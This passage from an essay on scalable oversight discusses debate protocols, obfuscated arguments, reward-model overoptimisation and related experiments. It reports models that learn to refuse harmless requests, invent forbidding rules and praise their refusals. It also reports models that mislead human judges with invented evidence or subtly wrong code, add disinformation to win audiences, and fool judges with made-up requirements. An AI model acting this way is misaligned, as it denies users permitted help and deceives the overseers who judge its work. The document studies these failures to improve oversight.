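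A developer with an answer key would pick a model from a good point in the cycle. Kenton and colleagues point out that without an answer key, nobody can easily identify the best version, so the developer has to rely on training to settle on a good policy. A cross-play test, which pits versions from different stages of training against one another, can help reveal cycling.

The cycling stops if honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever the critic does. Suppose the judge accepts a bluff only 75% of the time when the critic attacks the presentation. Honest answers now do better in both columns, so the proposer learns to give them and keeps giving them even after the critic stops testing the reasoning.

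Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, design rules under which honesty is a dominant strategy for both debaters. The best earlier protocol for the same problems guaranteed only that each dishonest strategy has some winning reply, and that reply may depend on the strategy in complicated ways. Li and colleagues claim that training is much more stable in practice when honesty is dominant. This seems plausible given the example above, but they don't prove it. Dominance may not help much early in training, because an honest answer and a false one can do equally well against a critic that hasn't yet learned to find errors.

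### Generative adversarial networks

Researchers had years of experience with two competing networks before they trained language models to debate. In a generative adversarial network, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, a generator turns random numbers into images and a discriminator estimates the probability that an image is real. The discriminator learns to tell real images from generated ones, and the generator learns to fool it. If real and generated images are equally common, the best possible discriminator assigns image *x* the probability

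D(*x*) = p_data(*x*) / (p_data(*x*) + p_gen(*x*)),

where p_data and p_gen are how often *x* occurs among real and generated images. At the equilibrium the two distributions are identical and D is one half everywhere.

Training often missed this equilibrium. Suppose the images are handwritten digits and the discriminator is currently worst at spotting fake 1s. The generator gains by producing only 1s until the discriminator learns to rate 1s as probably fake, and then the generator switches to 7s. The two can keep cycling through the digits this way. Practitioners use the term "mode collapse" for the generator's narrowing to a few kinds of output.

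An overly strong discriminator causes a different problem. In the original game, the generator minimises log(1 − D), whose slope with respect to the discriminator's raw score has size D. If the discriminator gives every fake a 0.001 probability of being real, the slope is only 0.001 and the generator hardly learns. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggested maximising log D instead, which has a slope of 0.999 at the same point. Debate training could stall in a similar way if the critic won nearly every contest, because good and bad solutions would then earn almost the same reward.

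Engineers eventually got these networks to produce convincing images, even without a guarantee of convergence. But at equilibrium, the generator's output only matches the data. Suppose a text generator learns from statements about some subject, of which 70% are true and 30% repeat a popular myth. At equilibrium it repeats the myth 30% of the time. A generator that produced only true statements would lose, because the best discriminator would give each one only a 0.7/1.7, or 41%, chance of having come from the data. In debate the judge replaces the data, so successful training leads to whatever answers persuade the judge.

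### Debate as a repeated game

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) apply no-regret learning to debate in *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*. Two debaters play the same game for T rounds, and each move is a whole argument. This is difficult because the number of possible arguments, N, is so large. If an argument is a string of 1,000 bits, N is 2^1000, far too many for an algorithm to consider one by one.

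They therefore give each debater an oracle, an imaginary subroutine that takes the opponent's past moves and returns the argument that would have done best against them. An exact oracle isn't enough, because earlier work had shown that an efficient algorithm with one can still have regret on the order of √N. One problem is that an opponent can predict and exploit a learner that always plays the best reply to the past. If the oracle adds random noise to the payoffs before choosing, regret falls to the order of √(T ln N). Ignoring constants, about 70,000 rounds reduce average regret to 0.1 in the 1,000-bit case.

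Assuming that an oracle can find the best of 2^1000 arguments in a single step solves the problem of size. Reinforcement learning has no such oracle, so it can miss a winning argument by never sampling it.

Chen and colleagues also tested the effect of noise in debates over 100 reading-comprehension questions, with GPT-3.5 as both debaters and the judge. Only the debaters saw the passage. One argued for the correct answer and the other for the most tempting wrong one, over at most five rounds. The researchers added noise to the scores that the debaters saw, sampled the debaters' words more randomly, or did both. When they did both, the judge chose the correct answer more often than with no noise (p = 0.045, one-tailed). This is weak evidence, because correcting for the three variants they tried would remove the significance. We can also learn little about training from it, because they didn't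 update any model's weights and assigned each debater its answer.

Buzaglo, Golowich and Hazan (2025), in *The Hidden Game Problem*, look for a guarantee that doesn't depend on N. They suppose that, whatever the opponent does, every argument in a small hidden set of *r* arguments earns at least 1, and every other argument earns at most some ρ below 1. Their algorithm starts with an arbitrary argument and repeatedly adds the best replies to past play. A best reply always comes from the hidden set, because any other argument would have earned less, so the algorithm soon plays only arguments from that set.

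They also bound swap regret, a stricter measure that includes what a player would have gained by replacing every use of one argument with another. The bound grows on the order of √(T *r*³ log *r*) over T rounds. Again ignoring constants, the bound on average swap regret per round falls to 0.1 after about 230,000 rounds with *r* = 10, and after about 460 million with *r* = 100.

But reward defines the hidden set. Buzaglo and colleagues suggest thinking of it as the grammatical or relevant arguments, and if the judge always rewarded flattery, it could just as well be the flattering ones. The true arguments would often fail to qualify, because the condition requires every argument outside the set to do worse even when the critic misses a flaw, and a false argument may then earn full marks. Buzaglo and colleagues think the condition fits debate, where some arguments consistently beat irrelevant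 ones, but beating every false argument is much harder. They allow that the condition may be restrictive in other domains, and they leave tests on language models to future work.

Both papers are about reaching an equilibrium. As Lechner and colleagues observe, both assume that the answer at that equilibrium is correct, and neither requires the debaters to learn what the judge accepts on new questions.

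### Learning what the judge accepts

In Lechner and colleagues' model, the only thing the debaters have to learn about is the judge. They show that the number of wrong answers the proposer gives is at most the sum of the two debaters' regrets, where the critic's regret excludes rounds that no critic could have won. So if both debaters keep their regret low, most of the answers are right.

This result depends on the critic's effort. In one example, the debaters face the same yes-or-no question every round, and the proposer can choose between two arguments. The good argument leads the judge to the correct verdict whatever the critic replies, while the bad one leaves the verdict to depend on the critic's reply. If the proposer starts with the wrong answer and the bad argument, and the critic always agrees, the proposer wins every round and never changes its answer. A critic that always disagrees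 exposes the error at once. Training that rewards the critic for winning should push it towards disagreeing, so this failure looks avoidable.

However, low regret isn't always possible. Another example mixes an easy question, on which the verdict is correct whatever anyone argues, with an unlimited number of hard ones. The answer to every hard question is "no", but to prove it against a hostile critic, the proposer has to guess which of two arguments the judge will accept. In the worst case, the proposer loses half of all rounds. A proposer that always guesses at random on the easy question does no worse than that, so it counts as optimal by this worst-case standard. If the easy question comes up every round, this proposer is wrong half the time, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake.

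Lechner and colleagues describe learning as impossible for opposed debaters in such cases, but their proof shows only that one pair of debaters that is optimal in the worst case fails, not that every pair must. A proposer that remembered the first verdict on the easy question would also make at most one mistake. Reward favours the truth on the hard questions too, because "no" wins half the time against a critic that always disagrees, while "yes" never wins. Ordinary reward-seeking would therefore probably succeed in this example.

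The results about wrong verdicts are harder to dismiss, because they apply even to cooperating debaters. In one example, the best deterministic learner makes *d* = 5 mistakes with a perfect judge. The same yes-or-no question comes up every round. Either the answer is "no", or it is "yes" and exactly one of 20 possible arguments proves it. The debaters can try two arguments per round, so they need ten rounds to try them all. If the proposer alternates between "yes" and "no" until then, it makes five mistakes.

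Now suppose the judge wrongly rejects the proof the first *k* = 20 times it appears. An argument that has failed 20 times could still be the proof, so the debaters have to try each one 21 times. That takes 210 rounds, and a proposer that keeps alternating makes 105 mistakes, in line with *d* × *k* = 100. The bound for ordinary online learning from labels, on an equally difficult problem, is about *k* + √(*kd*) + *d*, or 20 + 10 + 5 = 35, ignoring constants. Debate does worse because a single verdict can carry nearly all the information, and that is the verdict the judge gets wrong here.

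Random errors do much less damage. If each verdict had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the debaters could try each pair of arguments five times and go by the majority verdict. That would take 50 rounds and give the right answer about 99% of the time.

Random timing doesn't help if the errors are all in the same direction, though. In another of Lechner and colleagues' examples, the judge rules correctly for three of the four possible pairs of arguments. Debaters who choose arguments at random and follow the majority of past verdicts make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however long they play. If the judge also gives the wrong verdict in a random third of rounds, 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2 of the verdicts are correct, so the verdicts carry no information and the proposer is wrong half the time indefinitely.

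These theorems rule out a general guarantee that debate teaches the truth, but they don't predict how often real training fails. Their examples use hand-picked questions, whereas a language model learns from many contests at once and starts out knowing a good deal about the subject and about what judges find convincing. However, a judge could realistically have a consistent bias, which is much closer to the last example than to random noise.

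Lechner and colleagues suggest that training cooperating debaters might work better, but it isn't obvious how to reward them. In the theoretical model, cooperating debaters aim to minimise the number of wrong answers. They are never told this number, but they succeed because their algorithm accounts for every possible judge consistent with the verdicts so far. Reinforcement learning needs a reward signal, and without truth labels the only one available is the judge's verdict. If both debaters earn reward when the judge accepts an answer, neither is rewarded for pointing out that it is false.

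## What if a false argument is too complicated to refute?

The halving argument assumes that the critic can tell which half of a dispute contains the error. In the example of the 1,024 multiplications, the critic could do this by redoing the calculation. On harder questions, a proposer can defend a false answer with a long argument whose flaw neither player can find, even if the critic is certain that the answer is false. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated-arguments problem.

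Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A fast test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody has published its factors. A proposer claims that it is prime because it has no factors below some number X and none above X. The critic knows that one of these claims is false, but picking out the false one each time the range is split would amount to factoring the number. They don't expect this trick to work, because the critic can explain that factors are hard to find, so failing to find one is weak evidence that the number is prime. Their physics debates produced arguments without such an obvious weakness.

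### Debates between people

Barnes and Christiano ran debates with human debaters and human judges on physics problems, including ones about an iceberg and a ball on a string. To make the problems hard for the judges, they chose people who passed a test of critical reasoning but got at least one easy physics question wrong. Dishonest debaters could dodge questions or change what their words meant partway through, so the researchers added rules against these tactics. One rule, cross-examination, lets a debater question a copy of its opponent saved earlier in the debate, which has no information about later arguments.

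The new rules didn't stop obfuscation. As far as the researchers could tell, they could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they studied. The dishonest debater picks a supporting claim that would probably be true if the debater's answer were right and has about an even chance of being true otherwise. It argues that the claim is true and that the claim implies its answer, then defends each of these points in the same way.

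A version in formal logic shows why the flaw is so hard to find. To defend a claim X, the debater picks a statement B that nobody knows to be true or false, then replaces X with two claims: "if B, then X", and "if that conditional is true, then X". When X is true, both claims are true. When X is false, exactly one of them is false, and which one depends on B. After ten rounds of splitting every claim this way, with a new B each time, one false claim becomes 1,024 claims, of which exactly one is false.

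The physics evidence consists of worked examples rather than a measured success rate. Barnes and Christiano had not systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws.

### A thousand steps and five checks

Suppose a false answer rests on 1,000 plausible steps, one of which is false, and the judge has time to check five. If nobody knows where the flaw is, the judge can only pick steps at random and has a 0.5% chance of finding it. The judge would have to check 500 steps to have an even chance. Repeatedly splitting the argument in half doesn't help, because a critic that guesses which half contains the flaw at each of the ten splits reaches the false step only about once in 1,000 debates.

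A sound argument of the same length looks almost identical. Its five checked steps are correct every time, instead of 99.5% of the time. If half of all such arguments are sound, five clean checks raise the chance that this one is sound from 50% to 50.1%. The critic's objection is no more informative, because an honest critic facing an obfuscated argument can only say that there is a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest critic can say the same about a sound argument.

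The judge could reject every argument this long. That would stop the liar, but a proposer whose true answer takes 1,000 steps to justify would also lose. True and false answers to such questions would then earn the same reward, and training would favour whichever answer had a short, plausible argument. Honest arguments can easily be long. Barnes and Christiano drew up two for the physics problems, and each had around 30 claims with less than half the argument filled in.

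Small doubts also add up. If a judge is 99.9% sure of each of 1,000 steps and the doubts are independent, the judge should be only 37% sure that all the steps are correct. In the honest physics arguments, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single claim to side with the honest debater. Barnes and Christiano thought that requiring this much confidence was probably unreasonable.

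They concluded that debate can support a long argument only if the argument is small enough for someone to find a single flaw by searching, or robust enough that its conclusion is wrong only if it has many flaws. For example, if the conclusion fails only when 200 of the 1,000 steps are false, checking five random steps catches a false conclusion 67% of the time. Without robustness, debaters limited to polynomial time can settle roughly the questions with a proof short enough to write out and check, rather than all of PSPACE. Doubly-efficient debate works within that limit, while prover-estimator debate relies on robustness to go beyond it.

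### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) describes a debate in which the proposer must write out every step of its argument. The critic then names one step that it considers wrong. The judge checks only that step, against the few earlier steps it depends on. The proposer wins if the step is correct, and the critic wins otherwise.

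A critic that doesn't know where the flaw is can now find it by reading each step. Each one is simple enough for a person to judge, and the protocol assumes that the critic can predict that judgment. In the example above, the critic reads 1,000 steps and the judge checks one, so they always catch the flaw. The trick with RSA-2048 fails because the proposer would have to rule out about 10^308 possible factors one at a time.

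The theorem covers any problem that a computation can solve in *T* steps, including steps that consult human judgement. The honest side always wins with work on the order of *T* log *T*, even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays constant as *T* grows. "Doubly efficient" means that both the honest debater and the judge need to do only modest work.

People often disagree about a step, so the paper also gives a version that allows for this. The proposer states the probability that a randomly chosen person would say "yes" to each step, and a random draw that neither player controls settles the step. The critic can stop the debate to challenge a stated probability, and the judge then polls people to check whether it is accurate enough. In the paper's example, a model reviewing research on caffeine and learning says there is a 3/4 chance that a person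 would find a certain study flawed. If the critic objects, human raters assess only that study.

This version also requires that small errors in the judgements don't cause a large error in the conclusion. If every judgement's probability shifts by at most δ, the conclusion's probability must shift by at most *K*δ, for some modest *K*. The average answer among 1,000 people meets this condition with *K* = 1. The condition fails if the conclusion depends on whether an odd number of them said "yes", because even if each answer has only an independent 0.1% chance of being wrong, the odd-or-even result is wrong 43% of the time.

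Under this condition, the honest side wins at least 60% of the time. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict raises that figure. The number of human judgements grows with *K*² but not with the length of the argument. Even when *K* is 1, the published rules require roughly 20 million judgements per challenge. Researchers rarely try to keep the constants small in proofs of this kind, so a practical version might need far fewer.

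The bigger limitation is that the model has to write everything out. A model that produced a large software change would have to document every part fully enough to answer any plausible objection in advance. Many true answers have no written argument of manageable length. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts can reasonably be 90% confident in far more answers than they could justify to a layperson step by step.

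### Giving probabilities instead of finding the flaw

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, let the argument stay mostly unwritten and no longer require the critic to find the flaw. The proposer is the "prover", and the critic is an "estimator" that only assigns probabilities. The game goes as follows:

1. The proposer answers a yes-or-no question, and the critic states the probability that the answer is "yes". The proposer earns a small reward if a random draw from that probability matches its answer.
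2. The proposer says whether the critic's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into a few parts.
3. The critic gives a probability for every combination of true and false parts.
4. A random draw from those probabilities sets each part to true or false, which makes the whole claim come out as 1 (true) or 0 (false). The difference between this result and the critic's earlier probability is added to the proposer's reward if it said "too low", and subtracted if it said "too high".
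5. The proposer picks one part, which becomes the current claim, and the players return to move 2.
6. When the claim is simple enough for a person to judge, the human verdict replaces the random draw and the debate ends.

The game is zero-sum, and the stakes rise each round by a factor ρ, explained below.

Suppose the proposer uses the obfuscated argument with 1,000 steps, split into ten blocks of 100, then blocks of ten, then single steps. The conclusion is false, and the critic correctly gives it a probability of 0%. The critic's estimates assume that exactly one of the ten blocks is false, with equal chances for each, so each block is 90% likely to be true. When the proposer picks a block, the critic gives each of the block's ten parts 99%, and at the next level it gives each step 99.9%. These estimates are consistent, so the proposer can't expect to gain from the random draws.

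In the last round, the proposer answers that 99.9% is too low. It gains 0.001 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and loses 0.999 in the remaining one, for an average of zero. Answering "too high" also averages zero. The critic has therefore reduced the expected gain from obfuscation to zero without locating the flaw.

But a dishonest critic could give the same probabilities when all 1,000 steps are true. The honest proposer would then gain only 0.001 each time, and the two cases would look the same until a false step turned up, about once in 1,000 debates. Training on this argument would be no faster than training by checking random steps.

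### The stability condition

The protocol therefore needs the proposer's argument to be stable. A split is ρ-stable if, whenever each part has at most an ε probability of being wrong, the whole claim has at most a ρε probability of being wrong, however the errors are correlated. If the proposer splits each claim into three true parts, and does this six times over, there are 729 claims at the bottom.

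| | All three parts must hold | Any two of the three are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest chance that the whole is wrong if each part has a 10% chance | 30% | 15% |
| ρ | 3 | 1.5 |
| Debates needed for a clear training signal (order of ρ⁶) | 729 | 11 |

When the whole claim depends on every part being true, ρ equals the number of parts and the protocol does no better than random checking. When the claim can hold even if some parts fail, the critic can't defend a false probability for it by being slightly wrong about each part. The critic has to be badly wrong about at least one part, and the proposer can earn reward by choosing that part.

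The main theorem gives two guarantees. In a debate with *d* layers, an honest proposer can earn an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1), whatever the critic does, if its splits are ρ-stable and it knows the answer to every part. For any proposer, some critic can also limit the proposer's average reward to roughly that amount times the share of questions the proposer answers correctly. This second guarantee doesn't depend on stability, so a proposer with only an unstable argument for a true answer may go unrewarded, but a proposer still doesn't gain by obfuscating.

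The result concerns a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the proposer commits to a policy and the critic then finds the best reply. If each condition holds on all but a fraction ε/ρ^(*d*+1) of the questions, the proposer answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of them correctly in every approximate equilibrium of this kind. To guarantee 95% correct answers with ρ = 1.5 and six layers, each condition can fail on at most about 0.06% of questions.

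Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the critic's work as comparable to the proposer's, but that is true only in a theoretical sense. In the same example, with three parts per claim, their upper bound on the critic's work is more than 100 billion calls to the proposer, ignoring constants. A real critic might need far less. The proof also shows only that a good critic exists. Its construction repeatedly adjusts the critic's probabilities until the proposer can't distinguish them from the truth. Each adjustment requires the true answers, so ordinary training would have to find such a critic some other way.

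The theorem suggests a way to monitor training without an answer key. If the proposer's average reward stays below the level the theorem guarantees for an honest proposer, training hasn't succeeded. A high reward is harder to interpret, because a weak critic might let a dishonest proposer get just as much.

### Which questions have suitable arguments?

Prover-estimator debate is best suited to questions with a lot of overlapping evidence. Suppose two thirds of the published studies find that a drug works. The majority changes only if a quarter of those favourable studies are wrong. If each has a 5% chance of a fatal flaw, the majority changes with probability at most 20%, so ρ = 4 however many studies there are. The same reasoning could apply to a legal case with several witnesses, or to software with overlapping tests. However, the upper bound on the critic's work includes a factor of 2^(3*q*)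 for *q* parts, so the proposer can't name thirty studies at once.

The evidence also has to be independent. If three studies share one faulty dataset, the conclusion depends on that dataset, and having three studies doesn't protect it from the error. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, ask whether a human judge can tell when pieces of evidence are independent. In the comments on their post, Jacob Pfau gives the difficult example of whether a certain textbook uses theorem Y to prove theorem X. A mathematician who can't see the book might answer by judging which proof is natural, but it isn't clear what independent evidence for that judgment would look like.

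Prover-estimator debate is poorly suited to mathematical proofs, because one false step can ruin a proof. The competition solutions in Kenton and colleagues' experiment have this problem, but they are short enough to write out in full, so doubly-efficient debate suits them better. For larger questions, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using machine-checked proofs for the mathematical parts and prover-estimator debate for the rest.

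Barnes, also commenting on the post, doubts that the new protocol solves the examples she and Christiano described in 2020. She had always thought the difficulty was telling sound long arguments from obfuscated ones. A judge can already avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, so the protocol helps only if true answers usually have stable arguments. She thinks they possibly do, and that the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. Whether true answers usually have stable arguments seems to be the right question to focus on, and the theorems can't settle it.

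Two other assumptions matter in practice. The first, which Irving explains in the same discussion, is that the players have similar knowledge. If the proposer knows where the flaw is and the critic can't find it, the proposer can steer the argument away from it. The second is that the human verdicts are sound. Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, imagines judges who always rate gloomy claims as improbable. The proposer could word its claims to make the judges contradict themselves, and the critic would then lose either by disagreeing with the judges or by being inconsistent. Irving agrees that systematic bias is a big problem.

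### A first attempt with language models

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small Llama models to play an earlier version of prover-estimator debate. The questions came from QuALITY, a multiple-choice test of reading comprehension on long passages. Larger models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, stood in for the human judge. Guan and Hou updated the critic five times for each update to the proposer so that the critic could catch up, in line with the theory.

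Neither player clearly learned. With one-billion-parameter models, the critic's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the proposer's average reward was mostly negative. Models with three billion and eight billion parameters did little better. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, the parts often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the critic gave almost everything a probability near 50%.

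Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the game's incentives and the way reinforcement learning works. They argue that scale isn't the only cause, but their evidence doesn't establish this. The one-billion-parameter proposer barely moved from its starting policy, so the run is weak evidence of where successful training would lead. The models may have been too weak to break down a claim. Guan and Hou also trained the critic to match the larger models' truth labels instead of rewarding it for beating the proposer, so even a success would not have shown that competition works without such labels. They used shallow debates and did not test obfuscated arguments.

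Other experiments with language models mostly use simpler rules. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), for example, distinguish their protocol from both of these in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. Irving thinks experiments since 2020 have been too underpowered to detect obfuscation at all, and wants datasets built to provoke it. Barnes would prefer fewer, deeper debates with well-trained human judges, and would ask whether debate gives the right answer very reliably, rather than whether it beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin.

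## Is rivalry for approval enough by itself?

The simplest kind of competition gives no player a reason to attack a false answer, unlike all the protocols in the last section. Several outputs compete for a judge's approval and training makes the winners more common, but nobody comments on anyone else's output. For example, a judge might score several answers from a single model, with training favouring the best one. Two sellers compete in the same way if neither can reply to the other's claims.

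### Why accuracy rises and then falls

Suppose a model gives three kinds of answer. The judge accepts 80% of its correct answers, 40% of its careless wrong answers and 90% of its polished wrong answers, which are rare at first. Each round of training multiplies each kind's share by its acceptance rate, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%.

| Rounds of training | Correct | Careless and wrong | Polished and wrong | Judge accepts |
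|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 69% | 1% | 53% |
| 4 | 84% | 12% | 4% | 76% |
| 7 | 91% | 2% | 7% | 80% |
| 20 | 74% | 0% | 26% | 83% |
| 40 | 21% | 0% | 79% | 88% |

For the first seven rounds, training mostly replaces careless errors with correct answers, and accuracy triples. By then few careless errors remain, and the judge's slight preference for polished errors over correct answers starts to matter. The acceptance rate rises throughout, so training looks like steady progress to a developer without an answer key.

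Researchers call this overoptimisation. It is common when the judge is a reward model, a model trained to predict human ratings. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), training against a fixed reward model almost always raises the score it gives, but the outputs match people's real preferences better only for an initial period, and then the match often gets worse.

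Purely random errors needn't make quality fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) analyses a judge whose score is the true quality plus independent noise. Under fairly mild assumptions, selecting for high scores picks out lucky answers as well as good ones, so quality keeps rising, but by less than the score does. In the paper's experiments quality eventually fell, so such noise can't be the whole explanation. In the table, the judge's errors favour a particular style, which training can reproduce.

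Stopping at round seven would solve the problem, but only someone who can see the "correct" column would know to stop there. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a stopping rule that provably avoids the fall if the developer knows a limit on how far the training reward differs from the true one. The rule has to be safe for every true reward within that limit, so it may stop training while the answers are still improving.

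### When people are the judges

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) showed in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that this kind of training can produce outputs that fool people as well as reward models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward imitates human ratings. The researchers trained models of about seven billion parameters on QuALITY's reading questions and on programming problems, then gave people three minutes to judge each reading answer and ten to judge each program.

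| Task and source of reward | Change in human approval | Wrong outputs people accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general chat preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. On the reading questions, the trained models invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less. The programming reward depended only on passing the two easiest tests for each problem, which resemble the tests people write. After training, the model's wrong programs could pass every test the judges wrote, and its code was harder to read.

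In a control run, Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead. Correctness went up, and the model misled people far less often when it was wrong. This suggests that the cause was the reward, not reinforcement learning in general. The effect sizes may not carry over to current models or to judges with more time.

### Competing for customers, votes and likes

El and Zou (2025) made the rivalry explicit in *Moloch's Bargain*. A model wrote two competing messages about the same item. These were sales pitches for an electronics product, campaign speeches for a US congressional candidate or social media posts about a news story. GPT-4o-mini simulated twenty people, each with a different character description, who read both messages and chose one without seeing the source material.

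El and Zou then fine-tuned two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on the messages that most of the audience preferred. In a second version, they also trained the models to predict the audience's comments. They used 1,024 items per task for training and another 1,024 for testing. In the prompts, they told the models to stay faithful to the source.

Averaged over the two models, the trained versions beat the untrained ones in about 53% of sales contests, 53–54% of elections and 54–55% of social media contests. Qwen had the highest win rate, 57.5% on social media, but its sales results hardly changed. In the one case El and Zou tested with people, participants preferred the trained Llama's pitch to the untrained version's in 56.2% of 925 choices.

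El and Zou measured misleading content by having GPT-4o answer a fixed question about each test message. In elections and on social media, a message counted as disinformation if it contained any number or quantitative claim that wasn't in the source. In sales, GPT-4o judged whether the pitch recommended or justified conduct likely to be unfair or deceptive.

| Messages flagged as misleading | Untrained | Trained on winners | Trained on winners and comments |
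|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.9% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 2.3% | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 5.7% | 7.0% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 5.1% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 1.7% | 4.0% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 7.8% | 6.6% | 5.5% |

The paper reports a 188.6% rise in disinformation for Qwen, from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. Llama's posts also became more popular, but fewer of them contained invented numbers. El and Zou separately measured populist language and encouragement of dangerous behaviour, which both rose for both models, but neither measures whether posts are true.

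The disinformation measure is also rather crude. It catches a post that raises a bombing's death toll from 78 to 80, but it would flag a true statistic from outside the article, and it misses false claims that contain no numbers. People who checked 20 messages for each measure in the table agreed with GPT-4o on 18 of them, but 20 messages is a small sample for checking rates of a few percent.

The results also depended on the audience. When El and Zou described the simulated people only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city, training still raised win rates and made misleading sales pitches more common. But invented numbers in campaign speeches didn't increase on average, and on social media they increased in only one of the four combinations of model and training method.

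El and Zou conclude that optimising for competitive success consistently erodes alignment. Their results on truthfulness support the weaker claim that winning approval doesn't keep a model truthful and often makes it slightly less so. They didn't test an audience that rated each message on its own, so the experiment can't separate the effect of rivalry from that of training on approval.

### Does a better judge help?

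An obvious response is to use a judge that reasons before it decides. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using general requests with no answer key, such as essays. They treated the scores of gpt-oss-120b, a large reasoning model, as the standard and trained smaller judges to imitate them. They then trained policies against these judges.

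Policies trained against judges that gave a score without reasoning eventually got nearly perfect scores from their own judge and poor ones from the standard. This happened with judges of every size up to 14 billion parameters, and larger judges only delayed it. Policies trained against reasoning judges with four or eight billion parameters scored highly with the standard as well.

The high scores didn't mean the answers were good. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 outputs from a policy based on Llama-3.1-8B and found that it refused harmless requests, invented rules that forbade them and praised its own refusals. The standard model kept approving these outputs even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against the trick. The policy also fooled GPT-4.1, which had played no part in its training. On a creative-writing benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred the policy's outputs to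 those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

Testing a judge on a fixed set of answers wouldn't have revealed much of this. The 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning scored 87.8 for agreement with the standard model, where 100 is perfect, and the four-billion-parameter judge with reasoning scored 85.9. Yet training against them gave very different results. Liu and colleagues also found that the reasoning judges worked only if they had learned from the standard model's written reasoning. A plausible explanation is that they also picked up its blind spots, so a policy that learned to fool the judge could fool the standard model too.

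Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured truth directly on grade-school arithmetic problems. A Qwen model with four billion parameters wrote answers, judged them without an answer key and then trained to prefer the ones it had accepted. Zhou calls this self-play, though no copy of the model argued against the answers. To make errors more likely, Zhou used an answer format that suppressed the model's reasoning.

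After two rounds, the judge accepted 94% of the answers, up from 72%, but accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, the acceptance rate didn't become inflated and accuracy rose by about three percentage points.

Stronger and more varied judges helped only a little. A 14-billion-parameter judge accepted 77% of the trained model's wrong answers. A panel of three judges from different model families, which accepted an answer only if all three agreed, still accepted 55% in the most favourable of three runs. Training against that panel raised the share of wrong answers it accepted from 41% to 73%, and also made a 14-billion-parameter judge outside the panel easier to fool.

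This outcome isn't inevitable. In a repeat with a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, the judge's acceptance rate rose sharply in three of five runs and stayed roughly level in the other two.

### The bound and the remedy

Zhou also gives a limit on how far the judge's acceptance rate can exceed the truth. Let *a* be the share of answers that are correct and *p* the share that the judge accepts. If the judge accepts a fraction *f* of wrong answers and rejects a fraction *m* of correct ones, then

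*p* − *a* = (1 − *a*)*f* − *am* ≤ 1 − *a*.

This is nearly true by definition, since a judge can't accept more than 100% of answers. It is more informative to look at how close training got to the limit. With a starting accuracy of 21%, the limit was 79 percentage points and the gap reached 74. When the model could reason before answering, its starting accuracy was 84% and the gap was only 9 points out of a possible 16. The judge still accepted 54% of wrong answers in that case, but there were fewer of them to accept. The risk is therefore greatest for models working on questions they usually get wrong.

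The remedy is to make the judge write down its own answer before it uses the proposer's, and accept the proposer's only if the two match. When the judge was just told to recompute the answer, it still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. Requiring it to commit to an answer first cut this to 1.2%, even though it could still see the proposer's answer. If the judge works independently, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. A judge that solves 93% of the problems should therefore accept at most 7% of wrong answers.

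Zhou also trained the model with a version of this judge as the reward, one that solved each problem before seeing the proposer's answer. The judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, but accuracy stayed roughly flat. The change therefore stopped the judge from being fooled but did not make the model more truthful.

Longer written reasoning may explain part of the improvement. In the Gemma experiment, the judge that solved problems itself could write up to 2,048 tokens (short pieces of text), while the ordinary judge could write only 256.

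The judge must also be able to solve the problem, which is a bigger limitation. On programming tasks, Zhou picked the judge's favourite from 16 programs and compared the judge's acceptance rate with the share that worked. Having the judge commit to its own answer first narrowed the gap from 38 percentage points to 23 for a judge with 8 billion parameters, but widened it from 59 to 64 for one with 1.7 billion. The method also needs answers that a program or person can compare, which rules out most essays and research plans. If the judge can already solve the problem, the developer could use the judge's answer, whereas debate is supposed to help when the judge can't solve it.

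### Turning rivals into critics

Making the contest zero-sum isn't enough to change this. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues rewarded each answer by how often it beat the model's other answers to the same request. The policy learned to add made-up requirements that its own answer met and a rival's might not. GPT-4.1 often mistook these for the user's own requirements and marked the rival down. An eight-billion-parameter model scored 86% on a benchmark of difficult requests this way, nearly matching OpenAI's o3.

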